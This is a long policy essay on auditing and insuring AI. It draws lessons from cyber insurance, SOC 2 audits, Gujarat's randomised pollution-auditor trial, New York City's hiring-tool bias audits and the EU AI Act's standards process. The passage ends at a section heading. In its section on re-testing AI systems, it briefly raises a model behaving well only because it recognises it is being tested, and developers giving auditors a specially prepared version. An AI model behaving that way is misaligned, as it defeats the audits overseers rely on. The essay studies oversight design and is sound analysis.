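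In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials and businesses hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which defences worked, give discounts to companies that used them, and update their requirements at each yearly renewal. Regulators could take years to write a single rule, so insurers seemed better suited to a fast-changing threat.

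Insurers mostly relied on long questionnaires that asked whether a company encrypted its data, used multi-factor authentication, updated its software regularly and had a plan for responding to attacks. A company could truthfully answer yes to all of these and still have forgotten to turn on multi-factor authentication for some old accounts. Technical inspections would have found more. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that brokers and clients wanted light checks, and insurers feared losing business to less demanding competitors. Insurers tolerated weak checks even with their own money at stake, because they could stay solvent by charging everybody more instead.

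Insurers learned less from claims than officials had hoped. After a breach, the insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation, and some of these lawyers don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, for fear of lawsuits. Boiler insurers could examine the ruptured metal, but a cyber insurer may pay a claim without finding out whether the client's defences were switched on, so it can't work out which defences are worth a discount.

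Attackers also changed their methods. Insurers did not foresee the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they responded by doubling or tripling many premiums.

It is hard to tell whether cyber insurance reduced losses, because companies had no general duty to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, and most kept quiet. The United States did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents until 2022. Insurers' profits are a poor substitute for this information. If an insurer collects $100m in premiums and pays $80m in claims, then doubles its prices and pays $80m again, its profit rises sharply even though its clients have lost just as much.

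The missing figures also limit what Schwarcz and Wolff can prove. They show convincingly that insurers checked clients' security superficially, priced policies crudely and learned slowly. They conclude that insurance did little to strengthen security, but nobody knows how many breaches there would have been without it.

### Whether AI insurance would go the same way

Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be at least as bad for AI. Incidents may be harder to recognise. If a criminal uses an AI model to write malicious software, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. Experts also disagree about which safeguards work. Most AI products depend on a few underlying models, so one flaw could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's clients at once. Cyber insurers have a similar problem with Windows and Amazon's cloud service, and many have responded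 by excluding certain disasters and limiting how much cover they sell.

Some insurers are already seeking to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS cites an April 2026 report that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of these requests. Schwarcz and Wolff predict that insurers who do cover such damage will focus on limiting their clients' legal liability, perhaps by requiring "symbolic safeguards" that look good in court.

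The best reply is the example of multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* argues that insurers' anxiety about cyberattacks in the 2010s helped make it standard practice, and Schwarcz and Wolff themselves accept that insurers sometimes require it. An insurer can refuse customers who lack a safeguard without knowing exactly how much the safeguard reduces losses. It could likewise refuse to cover a refund agent unless a second system checked every large payment, even if it didn't know how to price the difference.

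Insurers' security requirements can raise the minimum, but they give companies no reason to exceed it, and insurers still have to verify compliance. It is also unclear how much insurers contributed to the adoption of multi-factor authentication, since customers who demanded SOC 2 reports were also pushing companies to adopt it.

Schwarcz and Wolff quote a 2025 IBM survey in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no access controls for their AI systems. This would prove that insurers should insist on access controls only if companies without breaches were much more likely to have such controls, and Schwarcz and Wolff don't give the number for those companies. Cyber insurers' claims records also lack this information.

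In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist prefer the example of fire insurance, which rewarded safer building in Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Fires, like steam boilers, are a better guide to AI accidents than to deliberate attacks.

Schwarcz and Wolff do think insurers could model self-driving car crashes fairly well, because crashes are visible and frequent enough to count. Fraud against the refund agent would be harder to model than car crashes but easier than ransomware. Shops would notice many of the losses in their accounts, so insurers would have plenty of claims to study, but the fraudsters would keep changing their tricks. Insurers could probably do some good if they tested agents repeatedly instead of relying on last year's claims.

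Schwarcz and Wolff's first priority is mandatory reporting of risks and incidents, such as California introduced for large AI developers in 2025. They admit that regulators, like insurers, are unsure which safeguards to require. But a regulator can compel companies to reveal their failures, which an insurer afraid of losing clients is unlikely to do. They add that cyber insurance would have been stronger if reporting rules had been introduced earlier. Mandatory reporting would therefore fix one of the main faults they find in insurance, so supporters of AI insurance have good reason to back it.

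### Britain's plan for a profession

The British government wants to raise professional standards in AI assurance. Its market study, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), counted 524 firms with about 12,600 employees, which added roughly £1bn a year to the economy. Only 84 specialised in AI assurance. Most of the others sold it alongside different work, such as consulting or software. This other work may give them useful experience, but a firm that hopes to sell a developer other services has an extra reason not to upset the developer.

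In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025), the UK government considered registering or certifying individual professionals, certifying their methods, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with the professionals, partly because the technical standards for the other two options are still limited. It promised to bring together interested organisations to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to set out what information auditors need from their clients. It also announced an £11m fund for new assurance methods.

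Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends stronger measures, including public membership registers, whistleblower channels and published disciplinary decisions. It also recommends requiring assurers to carry professional indemnity insurance once suitable policies are available, which would mean that someone loses money when an audit is negligent.

The SOC 2 dispute suggests that professional status won't be enough to make AI audits reliable. American accountants already have licences, an ethics code and peer review, yet the AICPA still had to tell reviewers how to spot copied work. A profession can expel dishonest auditors, but it has more trouble when an honest auditor carefully examines only the narrow system that the client selected.

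### How audits become paperwork

SOC 2 was a response to the misuse of an earlier audit standard, SAS 70. The AICPA issued SAS 70 in 1992 so that auditors could report on outside suppliers whose work affected a company's financial statements. After new accounting laws in 2002 increased demand for these reports, companies began to present them as proof of good security, although suppliers could choose which controls the auditor saw. According to *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, the research firm Gartner was calling this misuse "deceptive and harmful" by 2010. SOC 2 fixed part of the problem by giving every auditor the same criteria, but suppliers still decide which systems to include and which auditor to hire.

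The decline can happen without anybody lying. Suppose one auditor offers the refund agent's developer a report in two weeks for $10,000, using a template. Another wants $60,000 and two months, and might find something embarrassing. If the shops only check that a report exists, the developer gains nothing from paying the extra $50,000. The careful auditor has to cut its hours or lose the client. Underwriters Laboratories had few rivals, so it faced much less of this pressure.

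Auditors and their clients also tend to favour controls that generate policies, screenshots and signed reviews, because these are easy to produce and check. An attack on the working agent takes longer, and nobody knows the result in advance. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat indicates that changing who pays the auditor can make audits more honest, but an honest auditor will still collect documents if that is what the audit requires. The shops could change the requirements by asking how many of a thousand fraudulent requests the agent paid, and who sent them. The $10,000 report would not include this information, so the developer would have a reason to buy one that did.

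## Gujarat's pollution auditors: an experiment on who pays

Scandals show that some auditors lie for the clients who pay them, but not how common this is or whether different working terms would stop it. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 2009 its pollution regulator let a team of economists change the working terms of private auditors at half of the eligible factories in two cities. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the two groups of factories over two years.

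### The old system

The Gujarat High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each highly polluting factory had to hire a private firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a yearly report to the factory and the regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify a firm for inaccurate reports.

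But the factories chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying an average of $480 for an audit, and some reportedly cost as little as $200. Proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about $800, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless and hardly reviewed them. Factory owners went to court to end the scheme, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on the reports.

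The false readings clustered just below the legal limit. For suspended particles in boiler smoke, that limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit and only 7% above it. When a second team measured the same pollutant, it found 19% of factories in that range and 59% above the limit. If factories had cleaned up just enough to pass, the second team's readings would have clustered there too. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

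### The new terms and their results

A lottery selected 233 of the 473 eligible factories in Ahmedabad and Surat for a new audit system, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. The economists randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 and paid that auditor a flat $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually about ten days later. In the second year, the economists tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

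Late in the second year, the colleges also checked some of the factories that still hired their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues compared the two groups and found that the new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once and reported higher pollution where the new terms applied, so the improvement didn't depend on attracting more honest firms.

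A survey about six months after the last audit found that factories under the new terms also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a difference of about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the whole legal limit of 30. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research centre, reports a 28% fall. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

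Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Private auditors supplied the information, but factories probably cleaned up only where they feared the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

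Honest private audits may also find those factories more cheaply than extra public inspections would. In a parallel experiment, the regulator inspected some factories more often. According to the researchers' grant report on Grantome, compliance improved only modestly, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many factories to get a few to clean up. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the audit reform has costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300, but they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

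### Why payment can't take all the credit

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI auditing, cites the trial as evidence that audits are more accurate when a common pool pays for them. But the trial also changed who chose the auditor, how much the auditor earned and whether anyone checked the work. The economists made all these changes together because they had too few factories to test each one separately.

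The changes also depend on each other. If a pool paid the auditors but factories still chose them, factories would choose lenient ones. If the fee rose but nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could keep the extra money or share it with the factory. Repeating the readings would have a limited effect on its own as long as a reputation for leniency still attracted clients.

The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at the factories under the new terms rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, after declining through the first year. The bonus is the obvious explanation, but the economists did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed that January could have caused the rise. Auditors under the old terms also became more accurate soon after the colleges checked one of their factories, which suggests that the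 checks mattered too.

The old system was so bad that almost any serious reform might have improved it. Reform would help less in a market where most auditors already take their measurements.

### Evidence from other private inspectors

Clothing and electronics brands hire private inspectors to look for child labour, blocked fire exits and other violations at their suppliers' factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large company. Comparing audits of the same factory over time, they found that inspectors recorded 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the brand paid, or about 5.9 instead of 6.5. Inspectors also recorded 4% fewer when their team included someone who had inspected that factory before.

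These effects are much smaller than Gujarat's, but nobody returned to count the violations that the inspectors missed. Nobody randomised who paid, either. The brands usually decided, and interviews gave no sign that they based the decision on a factory's record. Since every audit came from the same company, the study can't show how much more lenient audits become when suppliers shop around for an auditor.

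Research on carbon offsets is more alarming but harder to interpret. Companies buy offset credits from projects that claim to reduce emissions elsewhere, and private auditors approve the claims. Giles and Coglianese argue in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025) that most of the projects that have been closely examined greatly exaggerated their benefits. In a related study of 95 overstated projects on Verra, the largest registry, they found that 64% of Verra's active auditors had approved at least one of the projects, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025).

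That figure shows that the failures weren't confined to a few rogue firms, but it doesn't measure how often auditors make mistakes. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) explains that the researchers deliberately chose projects that others had already criticised. Even an auditor who wrongly approved only 1% of projects would have a 63% chance of wrongly approving at least one in a hundred.

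### Other ways to choose and pay auditors

The least disruptive remedies still have the client pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. They also call for urgent exploration of other payment models. While the client pays, an auditor who wants next year's contract would still have a reason to be lenient.

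A regulator could instead assign the auditor and have the company pay a fixed fee. Gujarat adopted this approach after the trial. According to 3ie, which funded the research, the revised scheme of January 2015 included random assignment, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL says software makes the assignments, so officials can't steer a factory towards a friendly firm. The software probably costs little compared with the rest of the scheme. The regulator also has to set a fee that covers honest work, and keep enough staff to read the reports and act on them.

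Gujarat seems to have struggled with this. India's national auditor, the CAG, reviewed the reports of 26 industrial sites for 2017 to 2019 in a chapter of a 2022 report, *Other important issues*. It found that the pollution auditors' air readings didn't match other official data, and that the regulator hadn't pursued missing figures. The state had cut the regulator from 728 posts to 505 in 2018. The sites included power stations and refineries, while the trial had studied mostly textile plants, so the review can't show whether the trial's gains disappeared, but it suggests that random assignment needs an attentive regulator.

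Random assignment has another drawback when the audited system is complicated, because a new auditor might need weeks to understand a developer's models and internal tools. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in such cases, but Short and colleagues' results on returning inspectors suggest that familiarity makes them a little more lenient. Stein and colleagues add that public tendering can be inflexible, and that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest because they also sell consulting.

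A pooled fund breaks the financial link more completely, but it needs a source of money. The economists raised the money for their trial, which isn't a permanent solution. Taxpayers could pay, but then audits would compete with other public spending, and the public would bear a cost that the companies created. A levy would put that cost back on the industry, though it would have to be compulsory. If five frontier developers each needed a $2m audit, the fund would need $10m a year. An equal levy would be hardest on the smallest developer, while a levy based on revenue would make the largest help pay for its rivals' audits.

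A flat fee suited Gujarat because the work was routine, with three visits and a known list of pollutants. An AI auditor who finds something strange may need another month, and whoever runs the fund must be able to approve the extra money without asking the developer.

Insurers could also pay for the audits, as the Hartford company did for boiler inspections, and recover the cost through premiums. But these audits could be as narrow as the fire insurers' standards or as light as the cyber insurers' checks.

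If a repeat measurement costs as much as the original, repeating a fifth of the measurements adds about 20% to the measurement bill, whoever pays it. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accountants. It could do the repeat checks.

### Measuring an AI system twice

The trial worked because a second team could measure the same pollution with the same methods. Some AI tests could be checked the same way. Suppose an auditor reports that the refund agent paid one of a thousand fraudulent requests. If a second team sends the same requests and the agent pays fifty, the auditor would need to explain the difference. If it pays three, the difference could be due to chance, because an AI agent may respond differently to the same message.

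The second team would need the same version of the agent, but the developer might have updated it within ten days. The team would also need to arrive unannounced. Factories in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming and could run their filters harder that day, and an AI developer could similarly give an auditor a specially prepared version.

Repeat tests are better at catching dishonesty than at catching a poor test. If both teams use the same list of known tricks, their results will agree, and the first auditor will earn an accuracy bonus however poor the list is. If the second team invents better tricks and finds more failures, the first auditor may have been honest but less skilled. The developer can also distort the result by influencing the questions. *Outsider Oversight* criticises an audit of Pymetrics, a hiring-software company, for letting the company help frame what the auditors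 asked. Paying the auditors from an independent fund wouldn't have fixed that by itself.

Many important safety claims have no agreed measurement. An auditor may have to judge whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested, or whether managers would delay a profitable release over a safety concern. Brundage and colleagues think it isn't yet technically feasible for an audit to rule out serious deception by a developer.

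AI audits are more like audits of carbon offsets than audits of factory smoke. An offset project has to be "additional", meaning that the emission cuts wouldn't have happened without it. According to Accounting Today's *Auditors fail in role of safeguarding carbon offsets*, Coglianese and Giles point out that no measurement can prove this, so auditors must judge whether the assumptions are credible. Changing who pays would remove one motive for accepting weak assumptions. But a regulator couldn't easily tell a lenient auditor from one who had made a reasonable judgment, and it would have no correct reading to base a bonus on.

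One way round this is to test auditors on cases where the correct answer is known. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could plant known faults in test copies of AI agents and assign the copies at random to auditors, with some auditors working on the usual terms and others on the terms tested in Gujarat. There are too few frontier developers for a trial with hundreds of companies, but one developer could supply hundreds of altered copies. The results would show which terms lead auditors to report the planted faults, though an auditor who found those faults could still miss a danger that nobody had thought to plant.

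## New York City's hiring law: compulsory audits without a standard

Like Gujarat, New York City makes companies hire outside auditors. Its Local Law 144, the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, covers software that helps decide whom to hire or promote. The law sets no limit for the software to meet, whereas Gujarat's auditors could compare factory smoke with legal limits. The city council passed the law in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023.

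### What employers must do

The law applies to tools that use AI or statistics to score, rank or classify job applicants or candidates for promotion. It covers every stage from the first screening of CVs, but not software that searches for people to invite to apply. A tool counts only if it replaces human judgment or "substantially assists" it. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP takes this to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

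An independent auditor must check each covered tool for bias by sex and race once a year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. According to DCWP's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), auditors may not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, have helped to build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. DCWP doesn't approve auditors, so the employer can hire any firm that meets these conditions, much as Gujarat's factories used to.

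### The calculation

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose a shop's tool screens 200 applicants:

| Group | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 120 | 60 | 60 ÷ 120 = 0.50 | 0.50 ÷ 0.50 = 1.00 |
| Women | 80 | 28 | 28 ÷ 80 = 0.35 | 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70 |

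The auditor repeats the calculation for each race or ethnicity, and then for combinations such as Black women. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) explains that the race and ethnicity categories are the ones employers already report to the federal government.

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 doesn't adopt it or any other threshold. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool. According to DCWP's guide, the law requires no specific action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

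An impact ratio measures what the working tool did to real applicants, which a SOC 2 report doesn't have to do. But the measure is narrow. It doesn't cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. It also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates, so a tool that chose applicants at random would score close to 1.

Tools that give scores are harder to judge, because the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women did so, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.04 ÷ 0.16 = 0.25.

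### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the audits in the autumn of 2023. Acting as job seekers, the students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The search and a follow-up survey turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

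The researchers couldn't conclude from these numbers that most employers were breaking the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether the law applies. Suppose two employers buy the same tool. The first gives its score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision and gives 30% each to the CV and a written test. The second gives the score 30% and the other two 35% each. Only the first has to commission an audit, and applicants can't see the weights. If 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, 18 audit reports would mean 90% compliance, but if 200 did, compliance would be 9%.

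Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that break the law. An employer with no visible report may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have emailed its notices to applicants, posted the report where it is hard to find on its website, or decided to keep a finished report private. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so employers of lower-paid workers may behave differently.

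Civil society groups warned DCWP about the loophole while it was writing the rules. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reviews the 46 public comments on the final draft. Civil society groups frequently asked DCWP to drop the "substantially assist" test, arguing that employers would use it to exempt themselves. Industry wanted to keep the test, and DCWP kept it.

### What the auditors had to work with

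Groves and colleagues also interviewed 16 people who worked on these audits, between July and December 2023. Most liked the law's aim but thought it worked poorly. Data was a constant problem. The law binds the employer, but the vendor usually holds the data, and some vendors refused to share it or cited confidentiality agreements. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed a 50/50 split. Some auditors guessed race or sex from names, which the rules forbid.

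The city fixed the formula, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor said the firm would never do this, but the published summary would not necessarily reveal such selection.

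*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the audits themselves, shows how much this freedom matters. The researchers spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find, and by November 2024 they had 116, spread over 44 reports. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. If another 20 people had applied to the shop in the example without giving their sex, the women's true ratio could be as low as 0.56 (if all 20 were women the tool rejected) or as high as 0.96 (if all 20 were women it advanced). In several real audits, applicants without this information on record far outnumbered those with it.

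If an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor may pool data from several employers or use "test data", for which DCWP set no requirements. Some auditors gave random scores to invented applicants, which will produce roughly equal results for every group regardless of how the real tool scores people. Pooling is more defensible, but an employer that contributed 50 applicants to a pool of 10,000 could publish a ratio that barely reflects its own hiring.

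### Why an employer might keep quiet

An employer with a bad audit result has a good reason not to publish it. The maximum fine for one violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, though the law is unclear on whether each applicant or job advert counts separately. If the chance of that fine were 1% a year, the expected fine for not publishing would be about $5,500 a year. Wright and colleagues note that a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.70 would be useful evidence for the person suing. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

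Wright and colleagues suspected that the published reports were therefore a flattering selection. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios they collected were below 0.8, while auditors believed from experience that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that line. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits in their sample, which is compatible with Wright's figure. Wright's 13 distinct reports held about 30 ratios each, and if 2.3% of ratios are low and spread randomly across reports, about half of the reports will contain at least one. Some low ratios will also be due to chance, particularly for small groups.

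So some employers did publish poor results, and fear of lawsuits can't fully explain why others published no audits. But the published audits still can't show how biased the city's hiring tools are, because nobody knows what the unpublished ones contain.

### Enforcement by complaint

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) mostly waited for people to complain, and it received very few complaints. Its guide asks them for the name and type of the tool, which applicants will rarely know if the employer never sent them a notice. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

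The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 hotline. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Their firm, DCI, sells the bias audits the law requires and would gain from stricter enforcement.

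DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and the way companies posted results. DCWP hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit, so the review covered only employers that had at least tried to comply.

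DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak, because a law that lets employers exempt themselves in private will produce little evidence of non-compliance, however common it is. DCWP fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints, checks that employers renew their audits, and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified.

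Enforcement may become tougher under new leadership. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes Sam Levine's first ten months running DCWP. Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, has more money, more staff and a new research division, and algorithmic decision-making is among his priorities. In October 2026 he set out an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

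More inspectors could find missing or sloppy audits, but they couldn't penalise an employer under this law for an honest audit with a terrible result. DCWP wrote the "substantially assist" rule and could presumably propose a broader one, but setting a pass mark would probably need a new law. Illinois has gone further on this point. Since January 2026, it has treated the use of AI in employment decisions as a civil rights violation if the effect is discriminatory, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains.

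### A first generation of auditors

Defenders of the law say it was never going to work perfectly at first. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed called it "the first pancake", which always comes out badly but improves the ones that follow. On this view, the important result is that auditors now exist and have learned how to do the work.

Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 audit firms. Some vendors commissioned audits although the law doesn't require them to, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in the city. Auditors said that clients had begun to document their AI systems and discuss them with staff, and two said that this broader advisory work paid better than the audits. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe how their audit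 firm, Eticas, studied the published audits, identified good practices and built software to help employers comply. They offer the lessons to other cities and states that are drafting similar laws.

A body of practice should also lead different auditors to do the same job in roughly the same way, but the evidence suggests that they don't. An impact ratio divides a group's rate by the highest group's rate, so it cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained a ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when choosing the highest. Auditors who disagree about this simple calculation are unlikely to agree on harder questions, such as whether the data is good enough to use.

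They also disagreed about whether an auditor should advise a client on how to fix a biased tool. Some thought this was part of the job, while others thought it destroyed their independence. A few employers had asked another of their own departments to do the audit. One auditor judged whether tools had "passed", including tools for which most of the demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which that auditor had failed a tool.

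It is also unclear whether employers have kept auditing. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports for 2023 but could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of them. The other employers may have dropped their tools, changed how much weight they give the scores, or simply stopped auditing, and the law gives the public no way to tell which.

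## The EU AI Act: private standards and assessors under a public regulator

New York makes employers buy an audit of their hiring software but doesn't set a result the software must reach. The EU AI Act, by contrast, will make companies that sell hiring software in Europe meet a long list of requirements from December 2027, but will let them judge for themselves whether they have met them. The Act is the most prominent example of mandated AI regulation, yet it relies on private organisations to write its technical standards and on private firms for many of its outside checks.

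### How a high-risk system reaches the market

The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two groups: AI that works as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, and AI for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and biometrics. The refund agent fits neither group, so its developer would escape most of these duties. A hiring tool would go through five steps:

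1. The Act states essential requirements in general terms. For example, the developer must examine its training data for bias, and the tool must be accurate enough for its purpose. The Act gives no figure for either.
2. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, to turn these aims into technical standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts.
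3. The Commission checks each finished standard against the law. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a company following this "harmonised" standard meets the requirements it covers, which lawyers call the presumption of conformity.
4. The developer assesses its own tool, documents and quality management.
5. The developer signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and enters the tool in an EU database. It must then monitor the tool in use and report serious incidents.

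The EU has regulated products this way since 1985, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Harmonised standards remain voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow them has to prove in some other way that its tool is accurate enough, and a regulator may disagree.

A few systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, which is usually a private testing firm. A national authority checks that the firm is competent and then notifies the Commission and the other member states, according to *Notification*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Developers of biometric systems, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd, may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise they generally need a notified body. AI in a regulated product follows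 that product's existing procedure, which for medical devices often means an outside assessment.

Annex VII of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the assessor, called a notified body, access to the training and test data. The notified body can also run its own tests if it finds the developer's evidence unconvincing, but it may examine the trained model itself only after other methods have failed. A SOC 2 auditor has no comparable duty to test the product.

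The developer usually chooses and pays the notified body, as Gujarat's factories once chose and paid their auditors. A 2026 amendment removes that choice for certain systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the developer must apply to the Commission, which passes the work to a notified body. The developer still pays that body directly, and the amendment doesn't add the repeat measurements that kept Gujarat's auditors honest.

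### The standards are late

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission had requested standards in 2023, before the Act was final, but JTC 21 made slow progress. Smith blames the number and complexity of the standards, the need for agreement in an unusually large committee, and legal requirements that no international standard yet covered. In February 2025 about a dozen EU officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their structure, scope and level of detail.

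In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC gave themselves the option to skip the final vote on a draft and publish it if the public consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that comments from the consultation will then have to wait for the next version. The two bodies also set up a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that these measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

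Despite the shortcut, the EU postponed the rules in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and gave the late standards as one of the main reasons. The rules will now apply to the listed uses, including hiring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The change took effect six days before the original deadline.

Some systems will remain exempt after those dates. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 will be exempt until its developer significantly changes the design. If the tool is meant for public authorities, it must comply by August 2030 even without a redesign. Developers update AI products often, so many exemptions may be short. But companies will have a reason not to redesign an old tool, even if a redesign would make it fairer.

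JTC 21 has since finished one important standard, EN 18286 on quality management. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records its approval in June 2026 but lists it as "Not Harmonized" under the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, calls it a harmonised standard in force since 14 October. Its status matters because the standard creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

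EN 18286 mainly concerns how a company organises its work. The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose but judged it unsuitable, partly because the two define risk differently. A fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still lists as drafts the standards on risk management and trustworthiness, which should help a developer decide whether its tool is accurate and robust enough to sell. The committee has therefore finished the standard closest to a compliance audit before those closest to a safety audit.

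### Why a late standard delayed the law

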